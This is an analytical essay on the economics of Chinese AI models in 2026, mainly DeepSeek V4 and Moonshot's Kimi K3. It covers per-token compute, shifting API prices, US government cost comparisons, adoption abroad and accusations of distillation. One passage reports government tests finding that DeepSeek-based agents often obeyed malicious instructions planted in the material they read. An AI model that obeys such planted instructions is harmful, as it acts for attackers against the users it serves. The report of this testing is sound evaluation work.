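According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache memory when the input is a million tokens long. V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the memory. These are the company's own estimates for the longest inputs. The new design helps little with short questions, such as a request for a recipe, because attention requires little computation there and V4-Pro uses more parameters per token than its predecessors. By the rule of thumb of two operations per active parameter, V4-Pro needs about 98 billion operations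 per token, against 74 billion for V3.

DeepSeek also stores V4's experts as 4-bit numbers, half the size of V3's. V4-Pro therefore takes up roughly 800 gigabytes, not much more than V3's 671, despite having more than twice as many parameters. The smaller numbers save memory but don't speed up arithmetic on today's chips, which multiply them no faster than 8-bit ones. V4-Pro reads long inputs efficiently, but its accuracy drops on the longest ones. Hugging Face noted that on a test of finding particular items in a long text, the model scored above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but only 0.59 at a million.

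In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) says the model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. V4-Flash used 13 billion for both. Reading therefore takes less compute than before and writing takes slightly more, which suits agents because they read far more than they write. DeepSeek also says the model's cache needs a quarter of the high-bandwidth memory that the previous generation's did.

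### What DeepSeek charged

DeepSeek's prices changed far more than its technology did. The company charges separately for new input, cached input (input it has already stored) and output. The last column of the table shows what the 200-step agent job above would cost at each set of prices, with 500 tokens of output per step. The job uses a million tokens of new input, 99.5 million of cached input and 100,000 of output.

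| Prices in force | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Example agent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 | $3.53 |
| V4-Pro after the 75% cut, May | $0.435 | $0.003625 | $0.87 | $0.88 |
| V4-Pro from 16 August, peak hours | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $6.09 |
| V4-Pro from 16 August, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | $3.05 |
| V4.1-Flash from 10 September, peak hours | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $1.02 |
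| V4.1-Flash from 10 September, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.51 |

DeepSeek introduced the May price cut as a promotion due to end on the 31st and declared it permanent on 23 May, but raised prices twelve weeks later, in August. Rai (2026) reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that prices rose more than fourfold, which is true of output at peak hours. The price of cached input, on which agents depend, rose twelvefold at peak and sixfold off-peak. The example job cost seven times as much at peak as it had the week before, and more than it had at launch.

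These changes show that price is a poor guide to compute. When DeepSeek updated V4-Flash at the end of July, it said in its *Change Log* (2026) that the model's architecture and size had stayed the same. Two weeks later, the output price rose from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens at peak hours. A customer who inferred the cost of running V4-Flash from its price would have got an estimate almost five times as high after the change as before it.

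A chip shortage explains the price rise better. At launch, DeepSeek warned that it could serve only a limited amount of V4-Pro because it lacked high-end computing capacity. It expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in volume in the second half of the year, as ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) noted. *China's DeepSeek makes permanent 75% cut in V4-Pro AI model prices* (Sultan and Baptista, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether the May cut reflected a better supply of those chips. In the second half of the year the price went up instead, and DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably".

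The peak hours fit that explanation. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists them as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which is 9 am to noon and 2 pm to 6 pm in Beijing. Those hours fall in the evening and at night in New York and San Francisco, so American offices pay half the peak price throughout their working day, using chips that Chinese customers have left idle.

Low prices could also come from subsidies or a willingness to lose money. Semafor's *DeepSeek releases cheaper new AI model as China's price war intensifies* (2026) describes a contradiction in Beijing's policy. The government warns technology companies against "involution", the kind of ruinous price war that has hit Chinese solar panel and electric car makers, but its subsidies for their compute and electricity keep unprofitable companies in the market.

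Two pieces of evidence suggest that DeepSeek's recent prices cover the cost of serving customers. V4-Pro's parameters are free to download, so other companies can also sell access to it. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts R1 0528 input price, raises V4 Pro input price* (2026) logged it at $0.89 for input and $1.51 for output on 29 November on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. That output price was lower than even DeepSeek's off-peak rate, and companies with no stake in DeepSeek's reputation have little reason to sell at a loss for long. However, the listed price changed 47 times in 91 days, so one day's figure means little. DeepSeek also reported in December that V4.1 earned about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour per Huawei card at off-peak prices, according to 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*, a Taiwanese news feed. DeepSeek's figure is for a busy machine and excludes research and staff costs.

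### The US government's comparisons

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has twice compared the cost per task of DeepSeek's models with that of American models.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, V3.1, at a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The evaluation carried out an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to study Chinese models, so the Commerce Department had a political interest in the result. The finding is still believable, since a low price per token does not guarantee a low cost per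 task. But it shows only that a buyer could find an American model that did the same work for less, not that American models in general were cheaper.

The next comparison had a different result. CAISI (2026) tested V4-Pro in April and published its findings on 1 May. It excluded American models that did much worse than V4-Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI then compared the two models' costs on the tasks that both had solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

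CAISI's cost comparison used April prices. In May, DeepSeek cut all three of V4-Pro's prices to exactly a quarter of their April level, so the cost of any task also fell to a quarter, whatever its mix of tokens. If GPT-5.4 mini's price stayed the same, V4-Pro's cost relative to it fell from 0.47 to 0.12 on V4-Pro's best benchmark and from 1.41 to 0.35 on its worst. V4-Pro would then be cheaper on all seven benchmarks.

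That lasted only until August. The prices changed by different proportions, so the effect depends on the kind of task. With almost no cached input, the worst benchmark would cost 20% to 47% less off-peak than with GPT-5.4 mini, and 7% to 60% more at peak. The advantage also depends on OpenAI's prices, and by September OpenAI listed a newer small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, 73% below GPT-5.4 mini on both.

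CAISI's choice of GPT-5.4 mini as the reference model is open to objections from both sides. CAISI filtered American models by price per token, the measure that a cost-per-task comparison is meant to replace. The filter could therefore have excluded a model with expensive tokens that needed so few of them that it cost less per task than V4-Pro. On the other hand, GPT-5.4 mini was the American model most likely to look good on cost, and it is slightly weaker than V4-Pro. V4-Pro matched or beat it on all eight benchmarks for which CAISI published both scores, though the gap in their overall ratings, 800 against 749, is within the margin of error. Most businesses considering a switch in May were probably using a much more expensive model. GPT-5.5, for instance, cost $30 per million output tokens, 34 times V4-Pro's discounted price, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek makes its 75 percent discount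 permanent*.

The mix of tasks is a bigger weakness. Three of the seven benchmarks are mathematics contests and a fourth is a multiple-choice science exam. Only two, on software repair and hacking puzzles, involve an agent working through many steps. CAISI left out its own software test because its method could not yet handle partial scores. The comparison therefore provides the least evidence about the long jobs DeepSeek designed V4 to do.

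It is still sensible for a government to ask, as CAISI did, whether American buyers who care about cost have to choose a Chinese model. In May 2026, they barely had to, if at all. CAISI's evaluation also put V4-Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own report had estimated three to six.

### American models at low prices

American companies also compete for customers who want cheap models. Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company that tests models independently, scores them on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests in areas such as coding, science and office work. It also estimates each model's average cost per task in the index. The index became much harder during the autumn, so summer scores cannot be compared with those from November.

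| When | Model | Developer's country | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Luna | US | 51 | $0.21 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | US | 51 | $0.26 |
| Early August | DeepSeek V4-Flash | China | 50 | $0.03 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3, second-highest setting | US | 61 | $0.55 |
| September | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | China | 60 | $0.68 |
| September | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | US | 59 | $0.58 |
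| November, harder index | Muse Spark 1.3, highest setting | US | 37 | $2.39 |
| November, harder index | Muse Ember (Meta) | US | 36 | $0.14 |

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* put V4-Flash at 3 cents a task, against $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, both of which scored at least nine points higher. In August, DeepSeek raised V4-Flash's three prices by factors of 1.6 to 2.5 off-peak and 3.1 to 5 at peak. The same task would then have cost 5 to 8 cents off-peak or 9 to 15 cents at peak, still less than the 21 cents that Artificial Analysis (2026) had estimated for Luna in July.

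Among higher-scoring models, an American company had the price advantage. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that no model scoring 59 or more cost less per task, including GLM-5.3, the strongest Chinese model in its comparison. Meta used to give its Llama models away, but it now sells closed models as a low-cost supplier, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. The Decoder reported that Meta's earlier Muse Spark 1.1 had already beaten GLM-5.2 on coding at a slightly lower price (*Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less*).

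Muse Ember went much further. In Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, a page of test results from late November, Ember scores one point below Muse Spark 1.3 at its highest setting. It costs about a seventeenth as much and takes about four minutes a task, compared with fifteen for the older model. Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, scores 44 and costs $6.95 a task, fifty times as much as Ember.

Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, an open-weight model that it pitched as an American alternative to Chinese ones. A company can run Ergo on its own machines, as it would a Chinese model. Meta keeps Muse Ember's parameters private, so that model competes with DeepSeek only on price.

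### How quickly the price of a given ability falls

These releases allow estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of ability drops, but the estimates vary widely. Muse Ember nearly matched the score of Muse Spark 1.3 within three months, at a seventeenth of the cost per task. The price per million tokens fell about elevenfold, from $0.78 to $0.07 in the mix that Artificial Analysis' *Meta* uses, and the rest of the drop came from a cheaper pattern of use. But the highest setting of Muse Spark 1.3 was never good value, so the comparison overstates how far the best available price fell.

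DeepSeek's own prices give a smaller and probably more typical figure. The company says that V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Pro. The example agent job cost $3.53 on V4-Pro in April and between $0.51 and $1.02 on V4.1-Flash in September, a 3.5- to 7-fold drop in less than five months. Compared with the discounted price in May, however, the September job was up to 42% cheaper off-peak and slightly more expensive at peak. The rate of decline therefore depends on the starting date, and promotions make some dates misleading.

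Small models account for part of the trend. In August, Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new releases closely, marvelled at Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He compared it with models many times its size.

Over the same months the price of the best available model went up. The Decoder calculated that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 each cost 30% to 90% more to use than the models they replaced, partly because of changes in how many tokens they need. Chinese developers compete mainly for buyers who are content with last year's ability. The price of that ability falls sharply each year, so these developers have to keep beating lower prices. DeepSeek gave up part of V4-Flash's large August lead after about two weeks, and American rivals released cheaper models within three months.

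### Whether cheap models do more work for a dollar

Price differences can be very large for agents that reread the same text many times. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, calculated that rereading a stored text of 500,000 tokens a hundred times costs $0.15 on V4.1-Flash off-peak, $20 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 on Claude Opus 5. A company could therefore run a DeepSeek agent on jobs that aren't worth $20, such as checking every page of an old website for errors.

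Whether a company saves money by using a cheaper model depends on how often the model fails and how much it costs to check the results. Suppose a cheap model costs 3 cents an attempt and succeeds half the time, while a leading model costs $1.86 and succeeds 80% of the time. If a computer can check the results for free, each success costs 6 cents with the cheap model and $2.33 with the leading one. If a person has to check every result, at $5 a check, each success costs $10.06 with the cheap model and $8.58 with the leading one. The cost per success is the same for both models when a check costs about $3.

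Cheap models therefore win by a wide margin on work that software can verify, such as code with good tests, and often lose where a professional has to read the result. This fits the division of work Rhodium Group described among American businesses. Many buyers also do not compare costs closely. Franzen cites a survey of 170 larger companies in which only 47% said they rigorously track the costs and returns of their AI computing.

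### Use and dependence outside China

Downloads are the most commonly quoted measure of how widely Chinese models have spread. In the Brookings essay *China is running multiple AI races*, the China specialist Kyle Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers there now publish more adapted versions of Chinese models than of American ones. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen heavily in its customer service. *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that the cost of American models was pushing technology companies towards DeepSeek.

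Token counts are better evidence of use than downloads, which are free and may lead to no use. ITPro's *DeepSeek rocked Silicon Valley in January 2025* (2026) reports that a version of DeepSeek V3 processed 7.27 trillion tokens on OpenRouter during 2025, which made it the fifth most used model there. In October 2025, Google was processing that many about every four hours. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the share of cheap models, because it attracts developers who shop around, and they leave out everyone who runs DeepSeek's models on their own machines.

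Spending figures have a similar problem of scale. A November headline on 鉅亨網's feed says that nearly 90% of American companies' spending on open-source AI goes to Chinese models, but open models are the part of the market with the least to pay for. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) said that American companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do, because they charge for access.

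It is also unclear how much these users depend on China. A company that has downloaded V4-Pro can keep running it whatever happens to DeepSeek or to relations between the two governments. DeepSeek's paid service accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so customers can easily switch to it or away from it. Dependence would develop more slowly, through future versions. A business that has adapted Qwen will find Alibaba's next model easier to adopt than a competitor's, and it would lose that easier upgrade if Alibaba stopped publishing its models. ChinaTalk notes that some Chinese laboratories have already stopped releasing their models openly.

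Governments have other reasons to worry about widespread use of DeepSeek's models. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their material. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report that 鉅亨網 summarised. Officials hoped that publicity would deter companies without a formal ban.

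### Pressure on American profits

The step from cheap Chinese models to fewer American chips has the least support of any in the argument, though many people believe it. Rai described talk of a DeepSeek "death zone", a range of prices and abilities in which costlier or weaker models would have no reason to exist, as well as doubts about OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares fell below the offer price within a week. Just before the sale, Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a Chinese AI company, told American interviewers that Anthropic was only six months ahead of Chinese open models and that a valuation of $1–2 trillion would be hard to justify. Lee has an obvious interest in that view, and 鉅亨網 attributed the fall in the shares to several risks.

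After R1, investors feared that cheap Chinese models would reduce American AI spending, but it rose. Patria.cz's *Před rokem DeepSeek šokoval svět AI*, a Czech summary of a CNBC report, quotes the Morningstar analyst Brian Colello, who saw no slowdown in 2025 and expected spending to accelerate in 2026. According to Chan's testimony, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Those four fund much of their building with profits from advertising, shopping and cloud services, which DeepSeek does not threaten. They can also rent chips to customers who run Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed because they earn most of their revenue by selling access to their own models, and they buy much of their computing from the other four. If Chinese prices did reduce American investment, the effect would probably begin with OpenAI and Anthropic.

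Part of the pressure comes from distillation, which American companies consider unfair. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns. If the accusations are right, American developers are paying for some of the research behind the models that undercut them. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese laboratories publish original methods that American researchers take seriously. V4's attention design is a good example, because it reduces the memory that a long conversation takes up. Distillation can improve a model's answers, but it doesn't affect memory use.

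The price war also hurts Chinese developers, who have less money to survive it. ChinaTalk estimates that Gulf investors have put about $100 million into the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek lost researchers to richer rivals before V4 came out, and only began looking for outside investors in April 2026. By August, when it raised its prices, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Liang Wenfeng had to think about investors for the first time. OpenAI and Anthropic also have to think about investors, but they charge much more per token.

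### The view that China is running a different race

Chan argues that comparing the two countries' best models misses what China is trying to do. In this account, American companies are spending enormous sums racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match people at most mental work. Chinese companies and officials care more about making models efficient, getting people to use them and building them into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and education. On this view, an eight-month lag behind the best American model matters little if factories use the cheaper Chinese one.

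The description fits Chinese policy better than it fits the leading Chinese laboratories. Chan names DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who do talk about AGI, and they run two of the country's most important developers. Liang has said that DeepSeek's purpose is research and has shown little interest in products, an attitude ChinaTalk blames for the company losing ground to ByteDance in China. DeepSeek works on efficiency so it can keep building stronger models with the chips it has.

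Budgets and access to chips probably explain much of the difference in emphasis, as Chan accepts. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, or $18 billion a year, while the four American companies average more than $160 billion each in 2026. A company with a ninth of the budget and restricted access to the best chips would be unwise to compete on scale, even if it wanted to. If the restrictions were lifted, some Chinese laboratories might well join the race they are said to have stayed out of.

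A race for adoption does not avoid the chip shortage either, since every user needs inference. DeepSeek charges double during Chinese office hours because it cannot serve everyone at once, and Moonshot has too few chips to serve Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model. Publishing a model's parameters gets around the problem because foreign users then supply their own hardware. When DeepSeek announced V4.1-Flash, it invited anyone planning a deployment on 2,000 GPUs to get in touch. However, the company that owns those GPUs keeps most of the revenue, and outside China it will usually have bought them from Nvidia.

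## Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model with too few chips to serve it

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Independent testers ranked the model just behind the two strongest American ones. Liu's *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions two days after the release because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. On 27 July Moonshot published K3's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware could run the model. By then the White House had accused the company of copying an American model and using American chips it was not allowed to have.

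DeepSeek's releases had raised the question of how little a Chinese company could spend on a good model. K3 raised a question about serving capacity, because Moonshot evidently had enough compute to make a leading model but far too little to sell it to everyone who wanted it.

### What Moonshot built

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). By the usual rule of thumb, it needs about 208 billion operations per token, roughly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each token goes to 16 of the model's 896 experts, and keeping experts equally busy gets harder as their number grows. Moonshot calculates the allocation directly from the spread of the routing scores, instead of adjusting the scores step by step as DeepSeek had, so its engineers don't have to tune a sensitive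 setting.

Moonshot also reduced the memory that long inputs need. In most layers, Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing cache of earlier tokens with a running summary, which the model updates as it reads. A summary can lose details, so every fourth layer keeps a fuller record. SemiAnalysis lists those layers as a variant of the compressed attention that DeepSeek used in V3. Another new method lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers' results, whereas most models add them all together.

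Moonshot AI says in *Kimi K3* (2026), its announcement of the model, that new design, training methods and data together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, its model of July 2025. That is an ordinary gain for a year, since Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.8 every twelve months. If Moonshot's figure is right, its design kept pace with the trend, and the company probably needed something else, such as more compute or better methods in the last stages of training, to gain on its American rivals.

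### How K3 ranked in July and in the autumn

Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index, third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, developers preferred K3's web-page code to that of every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 was also strong at long office tasks. On AA-Briefcase, which tests how well models produce spreadsheets and presentations from large collections of files, it rated 1543 against Fable 5's 1574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). On the usual version of this scale, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 54% of the time.

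K3 did much worse at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20. Hacking is only one skill, but the gap supports Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan's warning that K3 would fall short of Fable 5 on real work. He thought so because many developers of open models tune them to popular benchmarks.

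Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 overtook K3 within days of K3's release, but K3 stayed ahead of other Chinese models for longer. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), a November paper, lists scores on a general capabilities index of 157.4 for K3, 155.6 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 155.3 for DeepSeek's August version of V4-Pro.

Moonshot released a successor, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. Artificial Analysis scored it 55 on an index that had become harder since July, second to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). No open-weight model had ever ranked so high, though OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in mid-November.

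### Making a model and serving it

A week before K3 came out, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs had too little compute to reach the frontier. That prediction overlooked the difference between making a frontier model and serving one. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, said that a small lab with good judgement can reduce the compute needed to make a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve ...".

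Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, because the computer also works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter. Moonshot did not say at launch how much data it had used. If it trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the run would take as much computation as 90 trillion tokens of inference. Google was processing about 43 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, so a service of that size would use as much computation as K3's training run in about two days. This rough comparison leaves out failed experiments and reinforcement learning, which add to the computation needed to make a model, and caching, which reduces the computation needed to serve one. Including them is unlikely to change the conclusion that serving a popular model takes more computation than training it.

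A company can train a model on the chips it has if it accepts that training will take longer. But it needs enough chips to serve customers at the busiest hour of the day, because they want answers within seconds.

K3's size made this harder. Moonshot stores the model's parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes before the server stores any conversations. SemiAnalysis found that K3 does not fit on a standard Nvidia server with eight B200 chips. Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more accelerators with fast connections. On the company's own service, K3 produced 32.9 tokens a second, less than half the speed of Fable 5 or Sol. Moonshot may have been slowing responses to serve more customers with the same chips, as DeepSeek had in 2025, but the model's size could explain the low speed equally well.

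Despite the pause, Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reported that investors had recently valued the company at about $50 billion. In October, Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3 and offered a version two to three times as fast for double the price. Its chip supply had probably improved by then, since it would have had little reason to cut prices if it were still as short of chips as it had been in July.

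### Why a low token price did not mean cheap work

K3 launched at prices far above those of earlier Chinese models but well below those of comparable American models. The economist Marco Taboga of Italy's central bank collected the figures below in October. The last column gives the cost of running every test in the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Output tokens per second | Cost of the whole index |
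|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 32.9 | $2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | 68.7 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | 57.6 | $3,753 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | 73.4 | $5,631 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | 52.0 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | 176.8 | $712 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but a finished task cost only about 10% less. Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task in its index at $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. K3 lost most of its price advantage because it wrote more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) notes that K3 produced about 130 million tokens over the whole index, against a median of 63 million for other models. K3's total cost for the index was 29% below Sol's, a larger gap than in the average per task, probably because that average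 weights the tests differently. The total was still more than three times that of GLM-5.2, a weaker Chinese model.

On the longer tasks in AA-Briefcase, K3 cost an average of $10.57 per task, about ten times as much as its predecessor K2.6 and more than Opus 4.8. K3 wrote 120,000 tokens over 83 turns (rounds of reading, thinking and acting), compared with 42,000 tokens over 54 turns for K2.6. At $15 per million tokens, K3's output cost only $1.80 per task. The other $8.77 must have gone on input, mostly rereading earlier text. If nine-tenths of the input came from the cache at $0.30 per million tokens and the rest cost $3 per million, K3 read about 15 million tokens per task, or 185,000 per turn.

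Each task also took 56 minutes, about 2.5 times as long as with Fable 5. The speed of Moonshot's service explains almost the whole wait, since writing 120,000 tokens at 32.9 tokens a second takes about an hour.

K3 was also expensive for the computing it needed. In July DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, so K3 cost 17 times as much for about twice the operations per token. DeepSeek's price was unusually low that month, but the gap is still too wide to be due to compute. Moonshot could charge this much because K3 was scarce and customers compared it with American models.

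Investors seem to have noticed how K3 differed from DeepSeek's R1. Taboga found that the Nasdaq 100 index fell about 3% around both releases, but different companies lost the most. Nvidia, the main loser after R1, fell only 4.6% after K3. The largest losses in July 2026 were at two other Chinese developers, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models (down 35.1%), and MiniMax (down 17.1%). Taboga's interpretation is that R1 changed expectations about how many chips AI needs, while K3 was one more strong model at an existing price and mainly threatened companies that sold little besides similar models. The price movements are weak evidence of cause, because company earnings, a general fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected prices in the same days.

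### Talent, distillation or restricted chips

Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, credited K3 to a small and very talented team whose research on design, data and reinforcement learning made up for much of the missing compute. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought the results were impossible to explain by distillation alone. Somaia added that Moonshot had built Mooncake, its in-house software for getting more out of its GPUs, precisely because it had too few of them. (The claim that scarcity causes efficiency had already come up over DeepSeek, with mixed evidence.)

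On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave a different explanation. He wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3, using a covert system built for large-scale distillation. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Fox Business that the authorities were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*.

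*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Most of the evidence the public could check came from elsewhere. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Text on the web could explain this, as it could for the DeepSeek models that called themselves ChatGPT, so the finding is suggestive at best.

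Anthropic had published more specific figures in February, linking more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. It said the questions concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, the skills at which K3 later did best. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, raised the main objection to Kratsios's claim, saying Fable 5 had not been available for long enough before K3's launch for Moonshot to train on it. That objection does not apply to Anthropic's accusation, which concerns earlier Claude models.

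Even if all 3.4 million exchanges became training data, they could explain only part of K3's ability. At 10,000 tokens each, a generous estimate, they would total 34 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but plenty for the final stages of training, where a few thousand good examples can change how a model reasons.

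Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying could produce good results on long tasks. If a model trained by imitation has a 1% chance at each step of departing from what its teacher would have done, the chance of at least one departure over the 83 turns of K3's average Briefcase task is 1 − 0.99⁸³, or about 57%. After that, the model faces situations that its examples never covered, and it has not learned to recover. Reinforcement learning teaches recovery because the model practises on its own mistakes. Moonshot could have done both, starting from Claude's answers and continuing by trial and error, so the argument applies only to copying alone.

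In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the charge against a wider group, accusing six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far. The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. That phrase seems too strong unless they meant only the final stages, because billions of tokens would again be a small share of a training run measured in trillions.

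The accusation about chips is harder to judge. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported that Moonshot had not disclosed which chips it trained K3 on. Footnotes to the company's announcement mention Nvidia's H20s, but only for running some of the tests. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers, someone broke American export rules. Renting them in Thailand is a separate matter. Patel pointed out that Chinese companies could easily rent GPUs abroad, and Washington issued a rule on the practice four months later. In July, Moonshot had too few chips to serve its customers, whichever chips it was using.

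### The replies from Moonshot and Beijing

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied the distillation accusation in an interview with Chinese state media on 20 July, two days before Kratsios's post. The company also told *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*. Those changes could plausibly explain K3's efficiency on long inputs, but they don't rule out distillation, because a company can change a model's design and still train it on another model's answers.

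Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, attributed the country's progress in AI to "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). On 27 July the commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", said that the charges had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a note to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. After the September advisory the ministry relied on the argument that distillation is widespread and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run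 *Global Times*.

### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Some people think Chinese developers publish their models because they have too few chips to serve them. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former government adviser, was surprised that Beijing allows the release of such powerful models. Ball attributed three-quarters of this to Chinese leaders not taking the dangers of AI seriously, and the rest to the companies' lack of chips to serve customers themselves. The second reason would make open Chinese models an unintended result of American export controls. Ball also thought hardly anyone would pay for Chinese models that lagged behind the best.

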